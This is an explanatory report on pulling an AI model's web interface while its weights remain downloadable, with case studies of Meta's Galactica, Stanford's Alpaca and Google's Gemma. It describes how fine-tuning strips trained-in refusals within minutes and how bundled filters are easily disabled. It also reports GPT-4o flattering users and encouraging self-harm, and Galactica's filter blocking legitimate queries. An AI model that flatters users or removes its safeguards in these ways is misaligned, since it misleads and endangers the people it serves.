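# Withdrawing an AI model's interface while its weights stay public

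## What a model release consists of, and which parts can be taken back

People can use many AI models through a web page while the model runs on the developer's computers, and they can also download some models and run them on their own. The developer can close the web page in minutes but cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded. In an early case in 2022, Meta closed the demo of Galactica, a language model for scientific text, after three days. Biologists, journal editors and governments had faced a related choice before, most notably in 2011–2012, when there was an attempt to publish papers on H5N1 influenza without the details.

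### From training to a laptop

A developer training a language model, here called Heron, starts with a very large collection of text and a program that contains billions of adjustable numbers. The program predicts how a piece of text continues, and after each round of predictions the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make later predictions more accurate. When training ends, the developer saves the numbers, called the model's weights, to a file. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes weights as the parameters that define a model's behaviour and capture what it has learned. Anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it.

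Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but copying a model's weights costs almost nothing. The finished file can also be small. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives figures for two real models. The smaller one has 20.9 billion parameters in a file of about 14 gigabytes, and it runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. The larger one took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips to train, but it can run on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. This report assumes that Heron is the size of the smaller model.

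The developer first puts Heron behind a web page. A page or app like this is an interface. It sends the user's question to the developer's servers, which hold the weights, compute an answer and send it back. No part of the model reaches the user's machine. Since every request passes through the developer's servers, the developer can watch for abuse, slow down heavy users, close accounts, improve the safeguards or end the service. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists all of these powers for developers who host their own models.

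The next step is an API, a connection through which other software sends requests to the hosted model. A firm that sells a program for drafting contracts can now build Heron into it, and the firm's customers may never see Heron's own page. The developer keeps the same powers, using access keys instead of logins, but sees less of the people using the firm's program. Hosting does not give the developer complete control. Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on a small set of chosen examples. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that customers can override a model's safeguards this way too.

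Finally, the developer uploads the weights to a hosting site such as Hugging Face, where anyone may download them. Heron is now an open-weight model, but not necessarily open source, because the developer may keep the training data and code to itself. Developers have good reasons to release weights, since researchers can then study the model closely, speakers of small languages can adapt it, and a hospital can run it without sending patient data to anyone. The developer attaches a weight licence, which sets private terms for the weights' use. Once a user has downloaded Heron, they can run it on a laptop without an internet connection.

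The table sets out what Heron's developer can still do at each point.

| Route | Refuse a user | Log use | Filter requests and answers | Patch | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page or app | Yes, by closing the account | Yes | Yes | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes |
| API | Yes, by cancelling the key | Yes, but with a narrower view of the final user | Yes | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes |
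| Download page on a hosting site | Only before the download, if applicants must ask for access | Downloads only | No | The developer can post a new version | The page, but not the copies |
| Copy on a user's computer | No | No | No | Only if the user installs the new version | No |

Once the weights are public, a cloud company can load Heron onto its own servers and offer it through its own web page or API. The cloud company can then log, filter and refuse requests to that service, which stays open even if Heron's developer closes its own page.

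### Why control ends with the copy

The controls in the first two rows of the table all work on computers that the developer runs. When the model runs on the user's laptop, the developer receives no requests that it could record or block. The user can also share the file, and every copy works as well as the first. This is the basic reason nobody can recall published weights. Tse and colleagues stress that a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are public. Their framework comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and from Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes weights itself.

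*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) shows that OpenAI could take back one of its releases but not another. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

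Removing the download page still has some effect. Bengio and colleagues call it a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, who may not find another copy, though a motivated person can look for one stored or uploaded elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* also describes halting downloads as a way to slow a model's spread.

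Publishing a model's weights does not by itself publish many of its safeguards. The Heron that people used on the web page was a system that combined a model with other software. One program screened each question before the model received it, and another screened each answer before the user saw it. Both ran on the developer's servers, and neither is part of the weights. The developer can include them in the download, but Casper and colleagues consider them trivial for a user to disable. According to the UK AI Security Institute, they can still prevent accidents and stop unsophisticated misuse, and they give other developers something to build on. When OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, it warned that some developers would have to add safeguards to match those around its hosted models.

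Other safeguards remain in downloaded copies because training has put them into the weights. If the developer trained Heron to refuse questions about weapons, it will also refuse them on the laptop until someone fine-tunes the refusals away. Researchers have tried to make models resist such tampering, but the UK AI Security Institute reports that fine-tuning on a few dozen examples can undo current methods within minutes. Users don't need the skill to do this themselves, because a capable team can remove the safeguards once and upload the result for anyone to download. In joint experiments, the Institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford found that leaving dangerous material out of the training data was more than ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences that developers add afterwards. However, developers have to filter the data before training,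 so this doesn't help one who has second thoughts after the release.

In law, at least, a licence can bind people who hold a copy of the weights, but often it contains no limits on use to enforce. Among the top 500 models in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), 61.4% had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0, whose terms don't allow limits on later use. About a fifth had a use policy, either in the licence or alongside it. Such policies rest on copyright, and it is unclear whether copyright covers weights, according to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024). The same paper argues that companies will probably comply anyway, because a breach exposes them to legal risk. People with less to lose may not comply. Özcan and colleagues point to the alleged use of Meta's Llama models for Chinese military purposes,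 which the licence prohibited. A licence can also give a hosting site grounds to act on its own. In *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2023) describe a takedown for which Hugging Face staff cited a section of the project's licence.

### Partial retraction, withdrawal, update and journal retraction

Partial retraction here means closing some routes to a released model or finding while leaving others open. Heron's developer does this when it closes the web page but leaves the weights on the hosting site, or when it deletes the download page while copies remain in circulation. A full withdrawal closes every route, so it is possible only before anyone outside the developer obtains a copy. In an update, the developer keeps the service running but changes what runs behind it, as OpenAI did when it restored the older GPT-4o.

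Retracting a scientific paper is a different act. According to the Committee on Publication Ethics definition quoted in *Amending the Scientific Record*, a journal retracts an article to correct the literature and warn readers that its findings are too flawed to rely on. The article normally stays readable. NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), a standard for publishers, treats removal separately, and Science Editor reports that it calls for the word "RETRACTED" before the title and a watermark on the text. Some publishers use "partial retraction" in another sense. For SciELO (2025), a publisher of open-access journals, it means a public notice that records problems in an article without cancelling it.

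A journal retraction changes how far readers should trust a paper, but they can still read it. Closing Heron's web page, by contrast, changes access to the model without showing whether its answers are reliable. This difference matters for dangerous biology, where findings are usually worrying because they are correct. A retraction notice calling such a finding unreliable would be false, and everyone could still read the finding.

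### Terms and precedents from the life sciences

The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) defines dual-use research of concern (DURC) as research that scientists conduct for peaceful purposes but that others could easily misapply to do harm, with little or no modification. The definition covers information as well as physical products, so it can include a published method.

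Gain-of-function research gives an organism new properties or strengthens those it has. WHO is concerned only about work likely to make potential pandemic pathogens spread more easily or cause worse disease. In a policy dated 20 July 2026, the United States Government (2026) defined a narrower category, "dangerous gain-of-function" research, as work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven listed ways and could seriously harm society. The policy replaced the 2024 American rules on dual use research of concern, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*.

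Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do by other means. OpenAI used the idea to assess whether gpt-oss-120b would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. It fine-tuned the model for harm and found that on most tests one or more existing open models scored close to it without any such tuning. It concluded that gpt-oss-120b would not be a significant advance. But small additions accumulate, and Bengio and colleagues warn that each release may look harmless compared with the one before it while the total risk grows substantially.

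Marginal risk can also be used to measure the effect of a withdrawal. If Heron's weights are public, closing its web page removes only the risk that the page added beyond the risk from the weights.

AI researchers turn to the life sciences because people there have argued for decades over whether to release information that can't be recalled. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research*, observed that biotechnology and computer security already had procedures and institutions for restricting the release of potentially harmful research. *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death* (2020) introduced the H5N1 case to researchers in language technology, and *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) used biology as an analogy because the field has long governed dual use research of concern. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous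 Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites H5N1 and the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA as evidence that scientists may restrict dissemination, although Asilomar was mainly about which experiments to run and under what precautions.

Biology's disclosure norms may not suit AI. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) cautioned in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that fields vary too much to assume one field's norms will work for AI. Biology's own arrangements are also patchier than the comparison suggests. WHO acknowledges in *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) that there is no international standard for weighing the risks and benefits of such research, and that journals screen manuscripts voluntarily and inconsistently.

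### Who loses access, who keeps it, and which harm falls

For every withdrawal, whether of a model or a finding, we can ask who loses access, who keeps it, and which harm is reduced as a result. For models, Tse and colleagues divide the people concerned into four groups. Ordinary users run what others have prepared. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine, professional teams can rework it thoroughly, and a few actors have resources comparable to the original developer's.

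Suppose Heron invents references, and students copy them from the web page into their essays. Closing the page stops most of that, since few of the students will install the model themselves. It doesn't stop a skilled programmer who already has the weights and wants to use Heron for fraud. Heron's developer also can no longer see what people do with the model once they move from the page to a private copy. Closing the interface to one of the largest open-weight models shuts out many more people than closing the interface to a model that fits on a laptop, because the largest models require expertise and expensive hardware to run.

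## Galactica in 2022 and the demo Meta closed after three days

Papers with Code, a team inside Meta's AI research group, built Galactica to help scientists find and use existing research. On 15 November 2022, Meta opened a public web demo of the model and released its code and weights. Meta closed the demo on 17 November, its third day, but left the weights public.

### A model trained on scientific papers

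*Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) presented the model as a remedy for information overload. Researchers can't read everything published in their field, and search engines only point them to more documents. The team hoped that a language model could absorb the literature and then write summaries, answer questions and suggest references. They trained it on 106 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). About 48 million papers supplied 83% of the tokens, and most of the rest came from code, reference works and scientific databases. Only about 1% came from ordinary web pages.

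The team released five models, from 125 million parameters to 120 billion. On a test of recalling equations, Galactica scored 68.2%, against 49.0% for OpenAI's GPT-3. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the largest model scored 20.4%. Google's PaLM, with more than four times as many parameters, scored 8.8%.

Galactica's results on truthfulness were much weaker. The largest model picked the true answer 26% of the time on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions on health, law, finance and other subjects. OPT, an earlier Meta model, scored 21%, but Taylor and colleagues still called Galactica's score low and concluded that carefully chosen training text would not solve the problem. They also wrote that developers would need some way to verify a model's output before building products on it.

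Galactica's method of producing references explains much of the criticism it received. The team put special markers around every citation in the training text. When the model reached an opening marker, it predicted the most likely title and author without looking anything up. It did best with well-known papers, but on obscure subjects it still produced a title and author, whether or not such a paper existed.

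### Three days of public testing

In a post promoting Galactica on its first day, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, wrote that it would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism* (2022), on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, preserves the post.

Scientists tried the demo on subjects they knew. Xu (2022) shared some results in *Galactica*, a chat thread for users of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Another member, Johan Commelin, entered "Liquid Tensor Experiment", the name of a project to verify a difficult proof by computer. The demo returned an article about an Xbox game of that name, including a release date, a developer and an alien hero called Rex.

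Some of Galactica's errors were obvious to a mathematician, but others were harder to see. Michael Black, director of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, ran a series of tests and found the answers wrong or biased every time, though they "sounded right and authoritative" (Vice, *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It’s Broken and Terrible*). Some of the references credited real researchers with papers that did not exist. In *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, Snoswell and Burgess (2022) asked about their own fields and got answers that used the right vocabulary but mixed up the details of related algorithms. They argued that an explanation only an expert can check is useless as an explanation. The AI critic Gary Marcus judged 85% of an encyclopedia-style article about himself to be false, according to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022).

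The demo also had a filter, which blocked legitimate queries and let harmful ones through. Vice reported that searches for "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) described the demo refusing to write about naked mole rats. Another user obtained instructions for making a bomb, and others posted serious-sounding articles on the benefits of eating crushed glass.

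Meta took the demo down early on Thursday 17 November. In a short statement, Papers with Code thanked people for their feedback and said it had paused the demo for now, but that the models were available for researchers who wanted to learn about the work and reproduce the results. It gave no reason for the pause.

LeCun later wrote in the comments under the blog post that the team closed the demo themselves because the reaction had so distressed them, and that neither management nor the press office made the decision. A year afterwards, Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president for AI research, told VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica, the doomed model* (2023) that the company wanted to make sure people "were not misled into using it". Both accounts may be true, but only Pineau described a harm that closing a web page could reduce.

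### What stayed public

Reports at the time disagreed about what Meta had left open. Xu noted on 19 November that the models were still available and linked to the project's repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Snoswell and Burgess wrote that anyone could still use the code. But *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* reported that only researchers who asked for the models could have them. Meta's statement that the models were available "for researchers" allows either reading.

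The project's own pages show that nobody had to request access to the weights. Ecosyste.ms, an index of public code, dates the repository to 15 November 2022 and its last change to March 2023. An early copy of the repository's front page on GitHub mentions the demo and has a one-line installation command, a list of the five models and a few lines of code that load one. The later version omits the demo but keeps the command and the list. Neither version has an application step. PyPI, the site from which Python programmers install packages, has the same instructions and directs users to Hugging Face for the weights. The Hugging Face page *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)* offers the largest model without a request form.

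Meta appears to have left the weights public deliberately. The model page's edit history at Hugging Face (2022) shows that the account mkardas, presumably belonging to Marcin Kardas, one of the paper's authors, added a logo on 6 December, nearly three weeks after the demo closed. In early 2023 LeCun said Meta had made Galactica "available to everyone".

The edit history also shows that Hugging Face staff disabled a second interface on 18 November, a box on the model's Hugging Face page where visitors could type a prompt to try the model. Deleting the files would have been a separate step, which other developers have taken with their models but Meta did not.

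| Part of the release | What happened | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Web demo | Meta closed it on 17 November 2022 | None once closed |
| Box for trying the model on Hugging Face | Hugging Face staff disabled it on 18 November 2022 | None once closed |
| Code | Stayed public | Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use |
| Weights in five sizes | Stayed public, with no application | Creative Commons BY-NC 4.0, non-commercial use only |

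The weight licence lets anyone, not just researchers, copy, share and adapt the files for non-commercial purposes if they credit the source. These terms are easy to miss as people repost the files. For example, another Hugging Face account has a repository named galactica-1.3b with an Apache 2.0 label, and KnutJaegersberg (2023), in *License*, asked its owner whether retraining had made commercial use possible.

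The largest model was still on Hugging Face in July 2026, when its page showed 701 downloads for the previous month. Microsoft Azure's catalogue lists the smallest one as *facebook-galactica-125m*. Researchers also kept using the models. *SciDFM* (2024), for example, compared a new scientific model with two of them.

In practice, whether people could keep using Galactica depended on their hardware. A user's converted copy of the 6.7-billion-parameter model on Hugging Face takes up about 13 gigabytes, or two bytes per parameter. At that rate, the largest model needs about 240 gigabytes and therefore a server, while the smallest needs a quarter of a gigabyte and can run on almost any computer.

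### Mistaken trust and deliberate misuse

The critics feared two kinds of harm. One was mistaken trust, where someone believes a false answer and acts on it or passes it on, but would stop if they knew it was false. The other was deliberate misuse, where someone wants the false text, for example to sell fraudulent papers, so a warning label makes no difference.

Black expected generated text to slip into real submissions, and invented references to spread from there into other papers. A careless author could cause this as easily as a dishonest one, and the people misled might never have heard of Galactica. Snoswell and Burgess warned separately of deliberate misuse, in which bad actors could mass-produce fake papers and overwhelm peer reviewers who already had too little time.

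Closing the page left far fewer people in a position to trust Galactica by mistake. As with the students in the Heron example, most of the people at risk could reach the model only through the page, and Meta's name and publicity had given them a reason to believe what they read. Google had a similar worry when it closed an access page for its Gemma models in 2025. Someone who installs Galactica has to write a little Python and will probably see some warnings first. The Hugging Face page has a warning that the model often hallucinates, or produces fluent falsehoods, and one example on PyPI shows a wrong chemical name with a note that it is wrong. Black thought that a hint about hallucinations was not enough protection, and a programmer can ignore one.

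The public as a whole benefited from the demo's closure for less than two weeks. OpenAI opened ChatGPT on 30 November, and it too gave confident false answers. VentureBeat reported that it had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. Pineau maintained that Galactica had hallucinated less than other models. A student who would have copied an invented reference from Galactica could now get one from ChatGPT, so keeping the demo closed soon prevented very little additional risk.

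People could still mass-produce fake science after Meta closed the demo. A fraudster who wants a thousand papers would do better to run a script on downloaded weights than to use a demo, and the project's own instructions include an example in which the model writes a paper from its title. The instructions mention no content filter, so a downloaded copy would probably also write about the subjects that the demo had blocked.

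Closing the demo did stop some deliberate misuse that took little effort. Pranksters and students who wanted a quick essay knew what they were doing, but few of them would have installed a software package to do it. The effect of closing a demo therefore depends on users' skill and willingness to make an effort, as well as their intent.

It is hard to judge how much danger remained in the weights. Critics had shown that Galactica wrote convincing nonsense, but three days gave them little chance to show that anyone was filling journals with it. The Decoder pointed out that similarly powerful open models already existed and that the flood of fake news people had feared from them had not appeared. If that was right, Galactica's weights gave fraudsters little that was new, and Meta lost little by leaving them up. This argument depends on the other models available in 2022, so it would not justify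 leaving up a model with a harmful ability that no other public model had.

### LeCun's defence and Ng's middle position

LeCun defended the project at length in the blog's comments. He wrote that Galactica was a research project, not a product, and that people should think of it as a very capable predictive keyboard that suggests the next sentence, reference or formula. He said most of the critics had never tried it, and he compared condemning it because someone had asked for an article on eating crushed glass to banning kitchen knives because people can stab with them.

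The knife comparison is a fair reply to some complaints about deliberate misuse, since anyone who requests an article in praise of crushed glass knows what they are getting. It does not answer Black's objection, because a reader cannot see which of ten references is invented the way a cook can see that a knife is sharp. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who runs the blog, also argued that strange prompts were legitimate tests if the team wanted the public to find weaknesses. He added that LeCun's own announcement had led him to expect whole papers, which a keyboard does not produce. Pineau later conceded part of this, telling VentureBeat that Meta had "probably misjudged" people's expectations and had released the model without a guide to responsible use.

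Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, took a middle position in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*. Ng admired the technical work, praised the researchers for responding quickly and asked critics to treat them with respect. But Ng saw a risk of large-scale fakery and would have preferred that the model be assessed more thoroughly before the demo opened, perhaps through limited-access trials to learn whether it was useful and how to reduce the harm. Ng thought it reasonable to hold Meta to a higher standard than a small company because of Meta's resources and its record with disinformation.

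In his letter, Ng credits the team with withdrawing "the model", although they had withdrawn only the demo. The difference matters for his proposal. A limited trial could have reduced deliberate misuse as well as mistaken trust, but only if Meta had withheld the weights until the trial ended.

Meta did restrict the weights of its next model, LLaMA, which it announced in February 2023. Researchers had to fill in a form to get them, and LeCun said this was because of the hostile reaction to Galactica. A week after the release, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan.

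### Stanford's Alpaca, March 2023

A group at Stanford University built a model on LLaMA and soon had to decide what to do about its own demo. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on 52,000 examples of instructions with good responses. In their first tests, Alpaca behaved much like one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, and they put the cost of reproducing it at under $600.

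Alpaca's developers opened a public demo knowing that it carried risks. Gizmodo quotes their warning that a demo could spread harmful content more widely and make spam, fraud and disinformation easier. To limit these risks, they added a content filter and a watermark, a hidden pattern that let them recognise Alpaca's text. According to *Stanford Alpaca* (2023), they also acknowledged at launch that the model got the capital of Tanzania wrong and would readily write misinformation.

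The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) reported that the group closed the demo on 21 March, about a week after announcing it. The group said that the demo had mostly served its purpose of making the research accessible, that hosting it was expensive, and that its content filters were inadequate. A closure need not be a judgement about safety. The host pays for the computing behind every answer, whereas people who download a model pay for their own, so a university group may have to close a page it considers harmless.

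AI Business' *That Was Fast* confirmed that the training data and fine-tuning code were still available for download. At that point the Stanford group had held back the finished weights, so former visitors to the demo could not download Alpaca itself. They would have had to get LLaMA's weights, from Meta or from the leak, and repeat the fine-tuning. Most visitors could not do that, but a competent programmer could for a few hundred dollars at most, and the rebuilt model would have had neither Stanford's filter nor its watermark.

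## Gemma in 2025 and the access page Google closed

Gemma is a family of open-weight models from Google. In late 2025, people could download the current generation, Gemma 3, send it requests through Google's API, or type questions to it in AI Studio, a Google website where developers try out models and build apps. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio on 31 October 2025, a day after a US senator complained that it had invented a criminal allegation against her. The API stayed open and the weights stayed public, as Galactica's had.

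### The hearing, the first letter and the removal

On 29 October 2025, the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing about officials who press technology companies to silence people. A week earlier, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck had sued Google over false statements by its AI tools. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, said at the hearing that Gemma had generated a false child-rape accusation against Starbuck and a statement that she had publicly defended him. Markham Erickson, a Google vice president, replied that hallucinations were a known issue in language models and that Google was "working hard to mitigate them".

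The next day Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, Gemma had produced a claim that a state trooper made such allegations during her 1987 campaign for the Tennessee State Senate, along with links to news articles. There was no such trooper, the campaign took place in 1998, and the links led to error pages or unrelated stories. Blackburn gave Google until 6 November to explain how this had happened, which tests and filters should have prevented it, what the company had done about political bias, and how it would remove the defamatory material from Gemma. She wrote that Google should shut Gemma down until the company could control it.

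*Senate Republican demands Google shut down AI model over false rape allegation* (Miller, 2025) reported the letter on Fox News on 31 October, and Google announced on X that night that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio. In the announcement, which VentureBeat quoted at length, Google described AI Studio as a developer tool whose users have to attest that they are developers. It said it had seen reports of non-developers asking Gemma factual questions there, had "never intended this to be a consumer tool or model", and was ending access to prevent confusion. Developers could still use Gemma through the API.

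The announcement did not address the details of Senator Blackburn's letter, according to a TechCrunch article reprinted by her office (*ICYMI in TechCrunch*, 2025). The timing makes it likely that the letter prompted the removal, although a single senator can't order a company to withdraw a model.

### Google's explanation

Karan Bhatia, Google's vice president for government affairs, answered Blackburn on 6 November. Axios' *Google responds to Sen. Blackburn in AI "hallucination" clash* (2025) reports that he called the false answers a technical issue common to large language models. He wrote that they became a problem when consumers used small open models that Google had built for developers to customise, and when a question contained a misleading premise.

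This description of the fault is sound. A small model can store few facts about most people, and when a question mentions a politician and a rape accusation, an accusation is a likely continuation. *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint* describes the invented links as typical of hallucinations and easy to produce on purpose. AI Studio also had controls that let visitors change how the model behaved. Gemma's smallest version has 270 million parameters, and VentureBeat considered the family best suited to small, quick tasks on phones and laptops. A developer might use such a model to sort emails or rewrite a paragraph, tasks that rely on text the developer supplies and don't require facts about Marsha Blackburn.

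Google's explanation is weaker as a defence of the page. VentureBeat pointed out that AI Studio is friendlier to beginners than Vertex AI, Google's other platform for developers, so people without technical training could easily end up using it. Google had provided a chat box for a model it considered unsuitable for factual questions, and took visitors' word that they were developers.

Blackburn and Bhatia also disagreed about whether Gemma was politically biased. Blackburn saw a consistent pattern of bias against conservatives. Bhatia told her she could see the same fault by substituting the name of someone with different views. Blackburn's letters give examples about two conservatives and no comparison with anyone else, so we can't tell from them whether the fault was political bias or affected everybody.

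### Blackburn's second letter

Blackburn (2025) rejected this reply in a letter dated 19 November, which her office published two days later with a press release, *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025). She disputed what she described as Google's claims that hallucinations are unavoidable and that removing Gemma from AI Studio had reduced the risk enough.

She began with the removal, writing that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma and that developers had already put the same weights into hundreds of applications. Closing AI Studio did not stop them from running the model or sharing altered versions of it. The model therefore "has not been contained" and continued to spread on platforms Google did not control.

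Blackburn was right about the copies, but her number should be read carefully. Google's published totals count downloads, not people, and one developer or automated system can download a model many times. The totals also cover every Gemma model since the first, not just the one that produced the false answer. They kept rising after the closure. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) reported over 400 million downloads and more than 100,000 user-made variants in April 2026, and *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) reported one billion downloads that August.

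She then disputed the claim that hallucinations are unavoidable, pointing out that Gemini, Google's flagship hosted model, did not invent any allegations when asked the same question. In her view, this proved that the harm came from Google's choices about design and release. She therefore rejected the distinction between consumer products and developer models as an excuse, because she thought it amounted to admitting that Google had released Gemma without safeguards it already knew how to build.

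The comparison with Gemini proves less than that, because Google hosts Gemini and can filter its answers or check them against a web search. One correct answer is also weak evidence that Gemini is reliable, and Starbuck was suing over Gemini's statements too. But Google could have built safeguards into Gemma's weights. For example, it could have trained Gemma to decline questions about whether a named person had committed a crime. A developer who wants an accurate app would have little reason to remove that refusal by fine-tuning.

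Blackburn ended by telling Google to shut down its AI models until it could control them. Google could have shut down Gemini and the Gemma API, though this would have been a serious loss for everyone who used them for other things, but it could not have shut down the downloaded copies, which she had just described as uncontained.

### What the closure did for the person defamed and the user misled

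A false accusation damages someone's reputation when other people read it and believe it. Before 31 October, a voter or an employer could have asked Gemma about someone in AI Studio and received an invented crime under Google's name. The closure stopped that for anyone who didn't write code. It probably prevented some harm to Blackburn and to others visitors might have asked about, most of whom can't get a company's attention. How much harm it prevented is unknown, since in her letters Blackburn doesn't mention anyone who believed the story about her.

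Closing the page did not meet Senator Marsha Blackburn's request to remove the defamatory material from Gemma. The model generates a new answer each time, so there was no stored article about a state trooper for an engineer to delete, and the next answer may accuse her of something else or of nothing. A programmer could still get the same kind of answer through the API the day after the page closed.

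The closure worked fairly well for users whom Gemma might have misled. Most people looking for information about Blackburn could use Gemini or an ordinary web search instead, and Gemini handled the question better, according to her own evidence. Galactica's users, by contrast, could soon move to ChatGPT, but it had the same fault as Galactica.

People who used Gemma inside other companies' products got no such protection. Someone who asks a question in a homework app may not know that the answer comes from Gemma, so they are unlikely to hear the news about AI Studio or Google's statement that the model isn't for factual questions. The app's developer decides whether to show them a warning and can also filter the answers or connect the model to reliable documents, so the developer is better placed than Google to prevent further false accusations.

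Malicious users lost almost nothing when Google closed the access page. A person who wants to smear a senator can make up the story and use any other language model to help with the wording.

The closure also hurt the developers AI Studio was built for. VentureBeat asked whether Google had saved developers' existing Gemma projects and got no clear answer. It advised companies to save their work before a model disappears, and noted that people without a local copy can easily lose access to software. Developers who take this advice will download the weights, so the next page closure will affect them less.

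### Gemma's return to AI Studio

Gemma was back in AI Studio about five months later. Google released Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026, and 9to5Google (2026) listed AI Studio as a place to use its two larger models, which have 31 billion and 26 billion parameters. In November 2026, the front page of the official documentation, Google DeepMind's *Google Gemma Open Models*, had a button that opened the 31-billion-parameter model in AI Studio. It is unclear whether Google ever restored Gemma 3 there.

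The new models may invent less than the old ones, but a visitor can again mistake a developer's tool for a reference work. Google's page is also no longer the only one where this can happen. Gemma 4 Online's *Terms of Service for Gemma 4*, dated one day after the release, offer free chat with the model in a browser without an account. A page like this would stay open if Google closed AI Studio to Gemma a second time.

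### A right to restrict use remotely

Google kept some power on paper over downloaded copies. The *Gemma Terms of Use* dated 24 March 2025, which were probably still in force that November, reserve a right to restrict use of Gemma "remotely or otherwise" where Google reasonably believes that someone is violating the agreement. The version of 1 April 2026, which still covers the models before Gemma 4, has the same clause. The terms apply to Gemma "regardless of the source that you obtained it from", so they are meant to cover copies from a friend or another website. Anyone who passes the model on must also pass on the restrictions. If Google ends the agreement because of a breach, the user must delete every copy.

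The right would not have helped Blackburn much, because it depends on a breach. Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* forbids generating content for deception or fraud, generating content that may harm people, and trying to get round the safety filters. These rules are mostly about what users set out to do, so a person who sincerely asks whether a senator has faced an accusation, and receives a false answer, has not obviously broken any of them. The terms also forbid illegal uses, so an operator who kept showing an answer after learning that it was defamatory might be in breach.

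Google would also need a way to enforce the restriction. It can do this on its own API, but it cannot remotely restrict a downloaded copy of Gemma. Some copies do include the clause. For instance, Mozilla's repackaged version of Gemma 2 on Hugging Face comes with a licence file containing Google's wording, but the user can delete that file without affecting the model.

That leaves "otherwise", meaning letters and lawsuits. These could work against a company that openly runs Gemma as a service. Google can find such a company, tell it to stop, and sue it in Santa Clara County, California, where the terms require all disputes to be heard. A company with customers and lawyers would probably give in, despite doubts about whether copyright protects weights. Google would be unlikely to learn of a breach by an anonymous user with a private copy, and could not send that user a letter.

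Google dropped both the clause and the list of forbidden uses with the next generation, Gemma 4. It released the model under an Apache 2.0 licence, a first for the family according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing*. Google said it chose this licence because the industry already understands its terms for changing and reusing software. Google could hardly have enforced the clause or the list against private copies, so it lost little there, but it did lose a legal argument against companies that host Gemma 4 irresponsibly.

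Google kept control of its own service. In the Google developer forum thread *GEMMA API. Important question*, a hobbyist asked about the rules and was told that people who use Gemma 4 through the AI Studio API are subject to Google's API terms and prohibited use policy, unlike people who download the weights and host the model themselves.

### Starbuck's lawsuit and answers from other people's copies

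Starbuck had been complaining to Google for almost two years before he sued. In December 2023 he posted on X that Bard, a Google chatbot that later became part of Gemini, was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him the same day. He complained again by letter on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and Google's legal department received both letters. He filed suit in Delaware on 22 October 2025, listing 22 statements that Google's AI tools had produced between 14 August and 17 October. They include accusations of sexual assault and claims that he had a criminal record. Google does not contend that any of them are true.

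Google asked the court to dismiss the case, and the judge refused on 24 July 2026 (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*). The ruling lets Starbuck go on to discovery, in which each side can demand evidence from the other. At this stage a Delaware court accepts the facts alleged in the complaint and decides only whether the claim could possibly succeed, so the ruling doesn't establish that Google defamed him.

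Defamation requires that a false statement reach someone other than its subject, and Google objected that Starbuck had not said who received these statements. He had described two people who asked him about things they had read in a Google AI tool, and Adams found that such general descriptions were enough for now. Starbuck had also alleged that false statements about him had reached 2,843,917 users, a figure he got from the chatbot. Google replied that he could hardly rely on a chatbot he accused of constantly making things up. The objection is strong because a model's weights hold no record of its conversations with other people. Adams still considered it possible that the figure was right and left the question for discovery.

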